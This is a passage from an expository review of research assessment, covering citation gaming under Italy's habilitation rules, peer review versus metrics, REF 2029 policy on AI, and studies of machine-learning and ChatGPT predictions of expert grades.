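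Gaming does not always reduce agreement, though. If every university inflated its citations by the same proportion, a ranking by citations would stay the same, and so would its correlation with panel grades. The damage comes from differences in how much universities inflate. Suppose these differences are unrelated to quality and have v times the variance of the honest citation scores. A correlation of r then becomes

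new correlation = r / √(1 + v)

In physics, Traag and Waltman found a correlation of 0.86 between the share of a university's articles in the top 10% by citations and the share of its outputs that peer reviewers rated four-star. If gaming added variation unrelated to quality, equal to half the existing variance in the citation shares, the correlation would fall to 0.70. It would fall further if weaker departments gamed citations more than stronger ones.

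In Italy, the formula's scores agreed less closely with reviewers' scores in the 2011–2014 round, when researchers knew that citations counted, than in the earlier round. But ANVUR changed the grading scale between the two rounds, so the drop in agreement is weak evidence of gaming. Citation data provide better evidence.

### Citations from compatriots

A 2010 law gave Italian researchers a more personal incentive than their university's share of funding. It required anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor to obtain a national habilitation. In the sciences and engineering, candidates generally had to pass thresholds on two of three indicators: their number of articles, their citations and their h-index. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) Citations to their own papers counted. In the first round, in 2012, each threshold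 was the median for people already in the post, so about half of Italy's full professors would have missed any given threshold for their own rank. A committee of five then judged the candidates who had passed.

Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for a response across the whole country. Researchers can raise their counts by citing themselves or by joining a citation club. Because clubs are hard to detect directly, the study measured how many of a country's citations came from compatriots, which it called inwardness:

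inwardness = 100 × citations from the country's own papers / all citations to the country's papers

A paper counts toward every country where one of its authors works. When one Italian paper cites another, Italy's inwardness rises whether or not the two share an author. Many of these citations are legitimate, since researchers build on their colleagues' work, so only an unusual rise would suggest gaming. Baccini and colleagues therefore used Scopus data on papers published from 2000 to 2016 to compare Italy with the other members of the G10, a group of eleven industrial countries despite its name.

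| Country | Change in inwardness, 2000–2008 (points) | Change, 2008–2016 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 |
| Germany | 1.69 | 5.47 |
| United Kingdom | 1.45 | 4.40 |
| France | 1.57 | 2.68 |
| United States | 0.14 | 2.87 |
| Average of the ten countries other than Italy | 1.18 | 3.55 |

Italy's inwardness rose from 20.6% in 2000, when it ranked sixth of the eleven countries, to 30.7% in 2016, when it ranked second. In 23 of 27 fields, it rose more in Italy than in any of the other countries between 2008 and 2016.

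If Italy's inwardness had risen after 2008 only as much as the average of the other ten countries, it would have reached about 26%. By a rough calculation, reaching 30.7% instead through extra domestic citations alone would have required about 7% more citations to Italian papers in total. An increase of that size could matter to a researcher just below a threshold. Its effect on agreement between a formula and a panel would depend on how much it varied between universities, which the study did not measure.

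Italy's inwardness began to rise faster in papers from around 2010, a little before the new rules. Baccini and colleagues attribute this to the delay between publication and citation. A researcher who started citing more strategically in 2012 would have cited papers from 2009 or 2010, so the change would appear in the figures for those years.

### Rival explanations

International collaboration also raises inwardness. If an Italian and a French researcher co-write a paper, later citations from any French paper count as domestic for Italy too. But Italy's collaboration rate was among the lowest in the group and did not suddenly increase. Italian researchers might also have moved into narrower specialties, where fewer people outside their own circle could cite them. Baccini and colleagues could not rule this out, but thought it unlikely to have happened in most fields at once and only in Italy.

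Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, raised three objections to the inwardness study. Inwardness is a share, so it can rise because foreign citations fall, even if researchers cite their compatriots no more than before. It also counts citations from co-authors' countries, and the study did not adjust statistically for other influences. The first and third objections are fair, but the one about co-authors matters little here because Italian collaboration was low and stable.

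Abramo and colleagues also objected that the study included the social sciences and humanities, where habilitation did not depend on citations. Including researchers with no incentive should make an effect harder to find. But Italy had the largest rise in these fields too, including economics. This is a problem for Baccini and colleagues, because the habilitation thresholds alone can't easily explain a rise among people who did not face them. Economists still had some reason to want citations, since the research assessment could put a well-cited article in a higher class, and Scopus categories mix authors from different disciplines.

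Abramo and colleagues then built their own model, covering 15,037 professors who held posts throughout 2001–2017 in fields with citation thresholds. They counted only references to a professor's own earlier papers. These references rose from 1.74 per publication in 2008–2012 to 2.00 in 2013–2017. Self-citation can rise without gaming. *The practice of self-citations* (2019), a study of candidates in the 2012 habilitation, pointed out that people who publish more have more of their own papers to cite, and that larger teams of authors may also produce more self-citation. After adjusting for these factors, specialisation and several others, Abramo and colleagues still found an increase of 9.5%, with a clear jump in 2013.

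| Group in 2012 | Remaining incentive | Increase in self-citation |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant and associate professors without habilitation | Needed it for promotion | 15.0% |
| Full professors | Needed to pass thresholds to sit on committees | 9.9% |
| Assistant professors with habilitation as associate | Would need another for full professor | 4.2% |
| Associate professors with habilitation as full professor | None | 3.3% |

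Self-citation changed as expected in the groups with the most and the least to gain. The increase among full professors is harder to explain, since it was larger than among assistant professors who still had a promotion ahead of them. Seeber and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern among 866 professors in four fields, one of which served as a control. In that study, the increase was strongest among those with the most to gain: assistant and associate professors, and those with relatively few citations.

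Abramo and colleagues nevertheless concluded that self-citation had not increased systematically, because 41% of professors had not raised their self-citation rate and only 22 of 14,259 showed an extreme rise. This conclusion does not follow from their results. A rise counted as extreme only if a professor added more than six self-citations per paper. Small increases among thousands of professors are harder to police and can distort a national indicator more than 22 extreme cases can.

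The increase they measured is too small to account for Italy's inwardness. They cite Fowler and Aksnes's study of Norwegian papers, in which 11% of citations were self-citations, or 21% counting citations by co-authors. If Italy was similar, a 9.5% rise in self-citation would add only 1 or 2% to total citations, compared with the 7% estimated above. The rest might come from citation clubs, from researchers outside the sample, such as those looking for a first post, or from causes unrelated to gaming. No study has separated these.

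*The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations* (D'Antuono and Ciavarella, 2019) gave the most favourable reading of the Italian data. It used a list of the world's 106,368 most cited scientists in 2017 and found that self-citation among the 2,303 Italians was distributed much as in Germany, France and Japan. But 2.1% of the Italians had cited themselves at least as often as everyone else had cited them, compared with 0.2 to 0.6% in the other five countries examined. The paper discounted this group as a small minority in the lower part of the ranking. Scientists on such a list also have the least need to inflate their counts, so the study provides little evidence about the people the thresholds were meant to sort.

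D'Antuono and Ciavarella also credited ANVUR with an improvement in Italian science. The 2017 list had 11.5% more Italians than a list based on 22 years of citations, and fewer people from each of the other five countries. The increase could reflect better research, but nothing in the comparison connects it to ANVUR, and citations traded between colleagues could have contributed.

Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, extended the analysis to 50 countries. They distinguished citations between compatriots from authors citing their own papers. The share of self-citations had fallen in most countries, but twelve had anomalous trends: Colombia, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, Malaysia, Pakistan, Romania, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Ukraine. All twelve had policies that directly or indirectly rewarded citations, which makes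 a purely Italian explanation less likely. Showing that the policies caused the anomalies would also require knowing how many countries with similar incentives had normal trends.

In the 2019 study, inwardness rose in every country. The difference is probably because that study counted only about two years of citations for papers from 2016, and self-citations tend to arrive early. This would have raised the figures for recent papers in every country, but it would not explain why Italy's rose so much more.

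### What a reviewer can correct

An expert who reads a paper without looking at its citation count can't be misled by an inflated count, even if they don't detect the gaming. This is the simplest way peer review is supposed to correct for gaming. A reviewer can also notice that a paper contains only a third of a study, with the rest published separately, or that a much-cited result is trivial.

Citation gaming is hard to detect by reading a single paper because the evidence lies in other papers. Baccini and Petrovich note that an author can hide strategic self-references in a long reference list, where a reader would see nothing odd. The pattern appears only when one adds up all the citations the author has received and finds that few came from anyone else.

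Direct evidence that assessment panels correct for citation gaming is hard to find. The obvious test would be to match papers that have unusually many self-citations with papers that have the same total citations but few self-citations, and check whether panels grade the first group lower. The British and Italian comparisons did not run this test.

The design of an assessment can also prevent reviewers from correcting the indicators' errors. In the first two VQR rounds, an article with inflated citations in a high-impact journal would normally have received the top class without anyone reading it. In the habilitation, committees could reject a candidate who had passed the thresholds by self-citation, but they could not normally pass an honest candidate who had missed them. Candidates therefore had as much reason to inflate their counts as they would have had without a committee. Baccini and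 colleagues conclude that mixed systems risk becoming systems run by indicators. That worry is reasonable where the indicator comes first, but it applies less to the REF, where panels read every output and may use citation counts as a minor aid.

Reviewers may repeat the indicator's errors. Bertocchi and colleagues accepted that Italian economics reviewers knew where an article had appeared and that this influenced them. If publication in a famous journal raises both an article's expert grade and the class the formula gives it, the two will agree even when the article is poor. A second reviewer who knows the journal will probably agree too, so averaging more reviewers would not remove the error.

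Reviewers who judge an article by its journal are partly protected against self-citation, because an author who cites their own paper ten times barely changes the journal's reputation. Those ten citations all add to the article's own count, so reviewers who look at that count are not protected.

Reviewers can also game citations. Abramo and colleagues describe referees of papers or grant applications who press authors to cite the referees' own work. These citations look like any others in a database, so excluding self-citations would not remove them.

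Another approach is to use metrics to detect gaming. *Quantitative research assessment: using metrics against gamed metrics* (Ioannidis and Maniadis, 2023) reviews practices ranging from gift authorship and citation trading to fabrication. However, automatic detection can flag the wrong people. Abramo and colleagues found an Italian researcher whose self-citation rate in one published list was 92%. When they counted only the citations the researcher had personally made, the rate was below 25%. Most of the rest came from a much more prolific co-author.

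### Countries that moved away from formulas

Italy stopped using the formula after two rounds. Since the assessment of 2015–2019, panels have graded outputs by informed peer review, and can consider citation data in fields where it is thought useful. Italy therefore no longer treats a class assigned by the formula as interchangeable with one assigned by a reviewer. Citations still had influence because reviewers could see them, and the change left the habilitation thresholds in place.

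In July 2022, European universities, funders and other research bodies published the Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment. Its signatories commit to basing assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review at the centre, and to ending inappropriate uses of the journal impact factor and the h-index. The word "inappropriate" is open to interpretation, and the agreement does not rely on any new finding about the accuracy of peer review.

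That December, Stephen Curry, Elizabeth Gadd and James Wilsdon published *Harnessing the Metric Tide*, the follow-up to *The Metric Tide*. It again advised against an all-metric REF. It focused more than the 2015 review had on using data to understand the conditions in which people do research, and less on whether citations could reproduce the panels' grades.

Australia had gone furthest in using citations. Its national exercise, Excellence in Research for Australia, relied on citation analysis in most of the sciences and on peer review elsewhere. In 2022 the government halted preparations for the 2023 round, partly because of the workload for universities. An independent review then recommended ending the exercise and warned against replacing it with metrics alone, because indicators can mislead without expert interpretation. Australia therefore stopped grading its universities' research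 in this way, an option that comparisons between metrics and panels tend to leave out.

### What metrics could still offer

These decisions do not refute the case that Abramo and D'Angelo, Pride and Knoth, and others have made for metrics in well-covered sciences. Advocates also argue that rewarding citations encourages researchers to do better work. The best-known evidence for the opposite view is Linda Butler's study of Australia. Abramo and colleagues report that van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström criticized the study in 2017 for paying too little attention to the impact of the research.

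Some of the gaming is easy to counter. D'Antuono and Ciavarella, who played down the problem, still advised evaluation agencies to exclude self-citations, particularly for young or less cited researchers. This would remove the easiest way to raise one's score, but not all the benefit of self-citation, since Fowler and Aksnes found that each additional self-citation led to about three citations from others within five years. It also would not stop citation clubs, and might make them more attractive.

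Replacing only the panels with a formula would save little. According to REF 2029, the assessment results help to allocate about £2 billion a year. Panel members' time in 2021 cost not much more than 1% of that annual sum, and the results are used for several years.

Counting everything a university publishes would save more, but it would also create the strongest incentive to game citations. Universities would no longer need to persuade a panel that their best papers were good. Every extra citation to any paper could bring in money, so managers would have good reason to encourage citations.

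### REF 2029 and the exercise after it

Britain has kept its expert panels for REF 2029, and the REF team published the final criteria on 11 November 2026, two years before universities must submit. Roberts (2026), in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, reports that panels in medicine and the life sciences will use citation data differently from those in the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics. Only one subject panel in the social sciences will use citation data, and none in the arts and humanities will. This largely follows the pattern of coverage and agreement in the earlier studies, although engineering had weak agreement despite good coverage.

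The criteria are stricter about AI than about citation counts, which can inform grades in some subjects. *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?* (Salmon, 2026) reports that panel members may not upload submitted material to an AI tool or use AI to judge quality. Roberts adds that the assessment process can use AI only for internal administration.

The ban covers panel members, but universities do much of the grading themselves when they decide what to submit. A team led by the University of Bristol found in 2025 that some institutions were already building generative AI tools for the REF. If universities use these tools to choose outputs, AI will affect which work the panels read, even if it has no effect on their grading.

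In December 2026, Catriona Firth of Research England, the English funding body, said that the REF was "not the place to experiment" with AI because of the money at stake. Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) also reports that she warned it would be a large challenge to make such tools socially acceptable. She did not rule out change after 2029, provided the funders had tested a new method and it was widely regarded as robust.

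The argument about money is a good reason not to let an untested tool set grades, but it doesn't rule out testing one. Funders could run the tool on a sample of outputs once the results were final, as ANVUR did with its formula for 2011–2014, so that no university would gain or lose anything. They could also give the same sample to a second panel, which would finally show how much British panels disagree. Like all the citation studies, though, a trial without rewards could not show how universities would behave once the tool's scores brought in money.

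Salmon reports that most speakers at the Universities UK conference where Firth spoke seemed to agree that the exercise after 2029 should look quite different. Wilsdon and Richard Watermeyer of Bristol thought the ban on AI would become increasingly hard to sustain. Gadd suggested paring back the REF and using it mainly to show how healthy research is in British universities. Christopher Smith, the incoming head of Research England, called thinking about future assessment a "critical priority" but said it would be a disaster if this undermined the current round.

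Firth, who urged people to "think carefully before we kill the REF", thought public confidence was a bigger obstacle to using AI than the tools' ability to evaluate research. A similar concern about acceptance helped to keep the panels in 2015. The four funding bodies expect to start work on the next exercise very soon, so they have several years to find out whether confidence in the panels is justified.

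## 2022 to 2026: machine predictions of expert grades

In 2021 the British funding bodies commissioned Mike Thelwall's group at the University of Wolverhampton to find out whether software could predict the panels' grades. The group received provisional REF 2021 grades for 148,977 individual journal articles, data that no outside researchers had seen before. These were nearly all the articles submitted by universities other than Wolverhampton. The group had to delete the grades by 10 May 2022, so nobody can try a newer method on them.

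### Citations against article grades

Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, compared grades with citations for 87,739 articles from 2014 to 2018. They took logarithms first, so that a few famous papers would not dominate the averages:

citation score = ln(1 + citations) / average of ln(1 + citations) for the same field and year

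An article with 19 citations has a logarithm of 3.0. If the average for its field and year is 1.5, its score is 2.

The rank correlations between citation scores and grades were positive in all 34 subjects, ranging from 0.02 to 0.57 in chemistry. Mathematics had 0.35. Physics, biology and medicine were also near the top, the arts and humanities were at the bottom, and engineering and the social sciences were mostly in between. HEFCE found much the same pattern in the 2014 grades, but it counted an article again each time another university submitted it. Articles with many authors tend to get more citations and better grades, so these repeats could have inflated HEFCE's correlations. Thelwall and colleagues removed the repeats within each subject and still found the pattern.

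They also looked for a citation level that guaranteed an article four stars, but found none. The 25 most cited articles did not all get four stars in any subject, although seven subjects came close. In most subjects, an article at the very top of the citation ranking was more likely than not to get a lower grade.

### The same article in front of two panels

Co-authors at different universities can each submit the same article, and about a quarter of the articles in the data were duplicates of this kind. They provide rare evidence of how far British panels agree. In their main report to the funders, *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) found that two different panels grading the same article gave it the same grade 58.9% of the time.

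About 38% of the graded articles had four stars and 55% had three. If the duplicates had the same mix, two panels grading at random would have agreed on roughly 45% of them, which puts kappa at about 0.25. Agreement between the two reviewers of an Italian article was about the same. But panels in different subjects apply different criteria, so two panels from the same subject would probably agree more often.

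It is unknown how often reviewers on the same panel would independently give an article the same grade. Copies of an article within one panel had the same grade 98.9% of the time, but this seems to be mainly because panels looked for duplicates and made the grades match. The archaeology panel apparently did not do this systematically, and its grades agreed for 86% of 44 articles. Thelwall and colleagues offered this figure as a weak guess at agreement within a panel. They then used 85% as a rough standard for human-level accuracy, so their target for the software had very little evidence behind it.

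### Predictions from a thousand inputs

The group used machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in graded articles and uses them to predict the grades of others. *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) describes the main test, on 84,966 articles. The program learned from half of the articles in each subject and predicted the grades of the other half. One- and two-star articles were rare and earned no money, so the researchers merged them, leaving three possible grades.

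The program had 1,000 pieces of information about each article. Nine covered the article and its authors, such as its citations, its length, the number of authors and how often other researchers cited their work. A tenth was the journal's citation rate, and the other 990 were journal names and words or short phrases from the title, abstract and keywords. Of 32 algorithms, those that combine many decision trees did best.

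Raw accuracy flatters the program, because always predicting the most common grade would often be right. The researchers therefore calculated how much of the remaining gap the predictions closed:

gain over baseline = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

In the best case the accuracy was 72% and the gain 42%, so the simple guess would have been right about 52% of the time. The gain was at least 30% in economics and six subjects in the health and physical sciences. In the arts and humanities and most of the social sciences, the program did little better than guessing.

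The table shows correlations between predicted and actual grades, for single articles and then for whole institutions.

| Subject | Articles | Institutions, average grade | Institutions, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| Economics | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.974 |
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| Biological sciences | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.995 |
| Chemistry | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.978 |
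| Physics | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.989 |
| Computer science | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.945 |
| Mathematics | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.984 |

Article-level correlations were lower still in engineering (0.27), sociology (0.18), law (0.10) and art and design (0.03). As in the citation studies, correlations are higher for institutional averages, and institutional totals mostly reflect the size of the institution.

In some fields, the program's thousand inputs added little to what citations alone could predict. Citations alone had a correlation of 0.57 with the grades in chemistry and 0.35 in mathematics, both slightly higher than the correlations for the program's predictions. This comparison puts the program at a slight disadvantage, because it could predict only three values. But in chemistry, the program was also most accurate when the researchers left out the journal and the text.

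### Why the group advised against using it

Thelwall and colleagues calculated that panels would have had 12,639 fewer articles to read if software had graded about a third of the articles in the eight most predictable subjects. But small submissions could have gained or lost up to 8% of their score, and submissions of more than 250 outputs up to 2%. The group thought these shifts "much too large to be acceptable".

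In a more careful design, the panel graded a random tenth of the articles, the program predicted grades for the rest, and the panel then graded the articles with the least certain predictions. This continued in rounds until the remaining predictions were 85% accurate. It would have spared the panels from grading 3,688 articles, or one in 40. Panel members' time in REF 2021 cost £24 million in total, so the saving could hardly have exceeded £600,000.

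Even then the errors tended to count against large institutions and, as under a citation formula, against high-scoring ones.

Thelwall and colleagues concluded that the program mainly used the text to identify articles from prestigious journals, although British panels are supposed to ignore where an article was published. The word "we" appeared in over 72% of four-star articles and under 44% of those with one or two stars. Phrases such as "here we show" were also associated with high grades, as were mentions of funding in medicine, probably because the *Lancet* journals include funding in their abstracts. The journal is a poor guide to an article's grade, since two articles from the same journal had the same grade only 49% of the time, or 67% in economics.

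In its report, dated 13 October 2022, the group recommended that the next exercise test such predictions without using them to set grades. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than seven weeks later, and researchers, including Thelwall, soon moved on to language models, which can grade an article without first being trained on thousands of graded ones.

### How a language model grades an article

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Most of the studies that followed used the same procedure:

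1. The researcher gives the model the REF's own instructions to panel members, about a page and a half long, reworded to tell it that it is an academic expert. Each of the four main panels has its own version.
2. The researcher enters "Score this journal article" with the article's title and abstract, and usually nothing else.
3. The model writes a short assessment and awards one to four stars.
4. The researcher repeats the request, typically 5 to 30 times in separate sessions, and averages the scores.

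The model's output is partly random, so an article's score can change from one session to the next. The score is usually three stars, so a single score is almost useless for ranking. But if one article gets three stars 30 times and another gets 25 threes and 5 fours, their averages are 3.00 and 3.17. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) attributes the benefit of averaging to what such variation shows about the model's confidence. Averaging does not correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

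Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, found a more direct route to the same information. A model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each candidate before choosing one. Suppose that when it reaches the score, it gives "4" a probability of 0.3 and "3" and "2" 0.1 each, with the rest going to tokens that are not scores. Dividing by their sum gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the weighted score is

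4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.4

In practice, the model usually assigns a much higher probability to one score. In one example, "3" had a probability of 99.7%, so the score came to 2.997.

The weighting helps because five repeats are a small sample. If an article has a 10% chance of getting four stars each time and otherwise gets three, it will get five threes 59% of the time and tie with an article that never gets a four, whereas the probabilities separate the two at once. But the improvement was small, partly because this method needs a short answer and the model's scores are slightly better when it discusses the article first.

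Asking the model how likely each score was did not work. More than half of its answers gave the same probabilities: 10% for one star, 20% for two, 40% for three and 30% for four. When Thelwall and Yang asked it to score those articles, it gave them three stars over 90% of the time.

### The department's average as the yardstick

Thelwall and Yang tested these methods on 96,800 articles from all 34 subjects of REF 2021, using ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024. Weighting by probabilities gave the best results in 24 subjects, which held 98% of the articles. It did poorly in the arts and humanities.

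"Best" here means that the model's scores correlated most strongly with estimates of the articles' grades. The REF publishes only each department's profile, so nobody knew the actual grades. Thelwall and Yang instead gave every article the average grade of the department that had submitted it, as most studies of this kind do.

The yardstick can make a good model look bad. Suppose differences between departments account for 10% of the variation in articles' grades, and the rest is variation within departments. If a model gave every article exactly the right grade, its correlation with the department averages would be

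√0.10 = 0.32

A model could reach a correlation of 1 with department averages by recognising each article's department and giving all of that department's articles the same score, regardless of their merits. Neither a high nor a low correlation therefore shows how well a model grades individual articles. Thelwall and Yang argue correctly that a higher correlation with the department average implies a higher one with the true grades if there is no bias, but whether there is bias is the main thing to find out.

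*In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) sampled up to 200 articles from each subject. Correlations between ChatGPT's scores and department averages ranged from 0.78 in psychology to 0.08 in philosophy, apart from −0.12 in clinical medicine. If the scores reflected only each article's own quality, the correlation could reach 0.78 only if differences between departments made up about 61% of the variation in quality. The sample may have met this condition, since *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (2024) notes that the articles came from only a few departments. Alternatively, the scores may have reflected something that a department's articles have in common, such as their topics or methods.

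Comparisons with citations have the same problem. According to Thelwall and Yang, earlier studies found that scores from ChatGPT 4o and 4o-mini correlated more strongly with department averages than long-term citation rates did in most fields. A model can also score an article on the day it appears, whereas citations take years to accumulate. But part of the model's advantage could come from identifying strong departments rather than strong articles. The obvious check is whether a model beats the 0.57 that citations achieved in chemistry, but this is impossible because those grades no longer exist.

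*Research evaluation with ChatGPT* compared the model's scores with citation counts and found a positive correlation in every field, including medicine. This suggests that the negative result for clinical medicine was more likely due to chance in sampling than to a general failure. But the method is meant to improve on citations, so agreement with them is only weak evidence in its favor.

### A test against colleagues' ratings

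Liv Langfeldt, Dag Aksnes and Henrik Karlstrøm, of a Norwegian research institute, worked with Thelwall on *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026). Instead of the department average, they used ratings of 58 individual articles from the University of Sheffield's Information School. Two colleagues had reviewed each article to help the school choose its REF submission, and a senior team had then given it one of four ratings. The ratings were private, so no model could have learned them from the web. The researchers also removed author and journal names from the files.

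Two versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each article 30 times. The scores rose with the school's ratings for every model and every kind of input, and the correlations were mostly moderate. ChatGPT-4o seemed to do best, but with 58 articles the differences between models could be due to chance.

With the full text, ChatGPT-4o gave average scores of about 3.1, 3.2, 3.6 and 3.7 to articles on the school's four levels, from lowest to highest. The agreement therefore came from separating the lower half of the scale from the upper half, which the model did fairly well. It hardly distinguished the top two levels. If these correspond roughly to three and four stars, it was weakest at the boundary that matters most for funding. With only the title and abstract, it separated these two levels slightly better, with averages of about 3.1 and 3.3. Gemini was even less useful, awarding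 three stars in 95% of 1,740 attempts when it received the articles as PDF files.

Langfeldt and colleagues also compared the written reports and found the human ones shorter and more specific. ChatGPT once produced an 800-word review of a 180-word abstract, and its reports repeated phrases from the REF guidance, often with no explanation of why they applied. When it was given only the abstract, its reports sometimes listed details of the method as missing although they were in the article. The school's reviewers thought one study's findings mattered only locally. Gemini's report described the same study as internationally excellent, and ChatGPT's described its significance as just short of world-leading. Authors rarely admit that their results are only of local interest, so a reviewer has to know the field to recognise it.

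The study concluded that the models could not replace internal reviewers, but might help to choose between articles with the same rating or identify those that need another reader. Internal review is a more promising place to save money than the panels, because universities spend far more on preparing submissions than the panels cost, and the ban on AI in REF 2029 does not cover this work. However, only choosing between articles with the same rating would save time, since the other use adds readers.

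### Statements about the research environment

Some of the highest correlations are for the statements that each department submitted to REF 2021 about its strategy, staff, income and facilities. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, had ChatGPT 4o-mini score 1,872 of these statements, telling it to be very strict. The rank correlation with the panels' grades was above 0.7 in 14 of the 34 subjects and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13. They also tried newer models on the 58 statements in communication, media and library studies. ChatGPT 5 reached a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for 4o-mini and 0.67 for Gemini Flash 2.5.

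The benchmark is better here because the REF publishes a separate result for each department's environment. The task may also be easier. ChatGPT 5 cited funding as a weakness in all 29 statements it scored at 3.5 or below, often quoting the amount. Inglis and colleagues showed in 2024 that a statement's themes, together with research income, doctoral degrees and staff numbers, accounted for 69% of the variation in panels' environment scores, equivalent to a correlation of 0.83. Their model was fitted to the same scores it explained, which overstates its accuracy, but the result suggests that these themes and figures can approximate the panels' grades.

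The method failed in clinical medicine, where ChatGPT 4o-mini gave the top score to 23 of 31 departments and the panel gave it to only 4. ChatGPT 5.1 did no better. Medical departments have large grants and expensive facilities, but the model was given one statement at a time, so it could not account for how common these were. Panel members read all the statements and could adjust their standard.

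ChatGPT's scores were inflated even more for impact case studies, in which universities describe the benefits of their research outside academia. *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT* (2024) reports that when the researchers entered the full text, ChatGPT gave 99% of the case studies four stars all five times, while departments' actual grades averaged 3.24. Scores based on the title and summary agreed best with the panels' grades, probably because the shorter input made the top grade less certain.

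### Quality, reputation, topic or style

It is still unclear what these scores measure. The simplest explanation is that the model recognises good research, if imperfectly. This fits the agreement between its scores and expert grades in nearly every field, and also at Sheffield, where the ratings were secret. The main evidence against it is that giving the model the full text adds so little to this agreement, although judging rigour requires seeing the methods. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* concludes from this that the model only guesses at a suitable score.

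"Guess" may be too dismissive, since an abstract contains the authors' account of what is new and important, and journal referees have already checked many of these claims. But claims of importance are not evidence of rigour, and a model that relies on them will miss the articles where peer review failed. Langfeldt and colleagues add that models can miss relevant details in long documents, so a model that handles long documents better might gain more from the full text. Most of these tests used models from 2024, which newer ones have long surpassed.

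Remembered reputation is less likely to explain the agreement for articles. REF profiles are public, but a model would have to combine two separate spreadsheets to connect an article to its university's results, and Thelwall found in tests that ChatGPT could rarely identify the department or journal an article came from. The Sheffield result also counts against this explanation. Environment statements, however, name the university or make it obvious, so ChatGPT's scores for them may reflect press releases about the university's REF success, or just its general reputation, in the training data. Reputation may also influence panels, in which case some of their agreement with ChatGPT is shared error. In a study of REF 2014, Pinar and Unlu found that members of the Russell Group of leading universities had higher environment scores even after allowing for size and income.

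A model's scores can reflect a journal's prestige even if the model hasn't memorized where an article appeared. The 2022 program used phrases typical of leading journals, and a language model could easily do the same. ChatGPT gives higher scores to articles in journals with more citations, although those journals may also publish better work.

Some evidence suggests that a paper's topic and method affect its score. Nunkoo and Thelwall found that ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to tourism research with complex statistics and lower scores to surveys. British panels showed a similar pattern in 2021, tending to give high grades to randomised trials in medicine and low grades to interview studies in several subjects. Agreement between the model and the panels can't show whether complex quantitative studies are better on average or whether both undervalue the same kinds of work.

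The most direct evidence of a difference between model and expert concerns style. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, took 99,277 articles and measured how hard their abstracts were to read, mainly with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level:

grade level = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Abstracts with a higher reading grade level had significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of the 34 subjects. Departments' average grades rose with reading grade level in only nine subjects and fell in six, including politics and education. In engineering, the correlation with reading grade level was 0.22 for ChatGPT's scores and 0.07 for the department average. In chemistry, the figures were 0.21 and 0.08. Citations generally had a weaker relationship with reading grade level than ChatGPT's scores did, and it was usually negative.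 Abstract length had no such consistent relationship with ChatGPT's scores, which were higher for longer abstracts in history and for shorter ones in clinical medicine.

Using department averages weakens this comparison too, because giving every article in a department the same grade would hide much of any preference experts had for complex abstracts. Kousha and Thelwall therefore repeated the analysis with individual scores for 500 articles in each of six health and life science subjects. In clinical medicine, the abstract's reading grade level had a correlation of 0.33 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.12 with those of the expert, Thelwall himself, who had estimated the REF grade each article deserved.

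One person's scores contain a lot of random error, which lowers any correlation, while ChatGPT's scores were averages over many requests. A rough correction is to divide the expert's correlation by the square root of the correlation between two experts. If two experts' scores correlate at about 0.3, close to the agreement between Italian reviewers, 0.12 becomes 0.23, which closes about half of the gap. The rest could be because ChatGPT really does prefer difficult prose, or because the work described in complex abstracts has some other feature that ChatGPT rewards more than Thelwall does.

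Researchers could decide between these explanations by rewriting the same abstracts in plainer and more complicated language, without changing the content, and checking whether the scores change. Kousha and Thelwall did not run this experiment, but they point out that authors might rewrite their abstracts this way if the scores ever mattered. Anyone can lengthen the sentences in an abstract in a few minutes, while collecting extra citations takes years or the help of colleagues.

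## 2024 to 2026: AI reviewers compared with human reviewers

National assessments mostly grade articles that journal referees have already approved, whereas the referees must decide whether new work is sound enough to publish. Automated researchers, AI systems that propose, run and write up research with little human help, make the referees' job harder because they can produce papers faster than people can read them. One such system, the AI Scientist from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, typically produces a machine-learning paper in anywhere from a few hours to a little over 15 hours, and users can run many copies at once.

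Human reviewers were already scarce. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that AAAI, a large annual AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to handle them. Developers of automated researchers also need reviews to tell whether a change to the system has improved its papers. Sakana's team therefore built an automated reviewer as well.

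### The AI Scientist's reviewer

The first version, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and cost 25 to 50 cents per review. Showing the model an example review and having it revise its own work each raised its accuracy by about two percentage points. Combining five reviews made the results steadier but hardly more accurate. When the team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, the reviewer at first accepted 95% of the papers that the conference had rejected.

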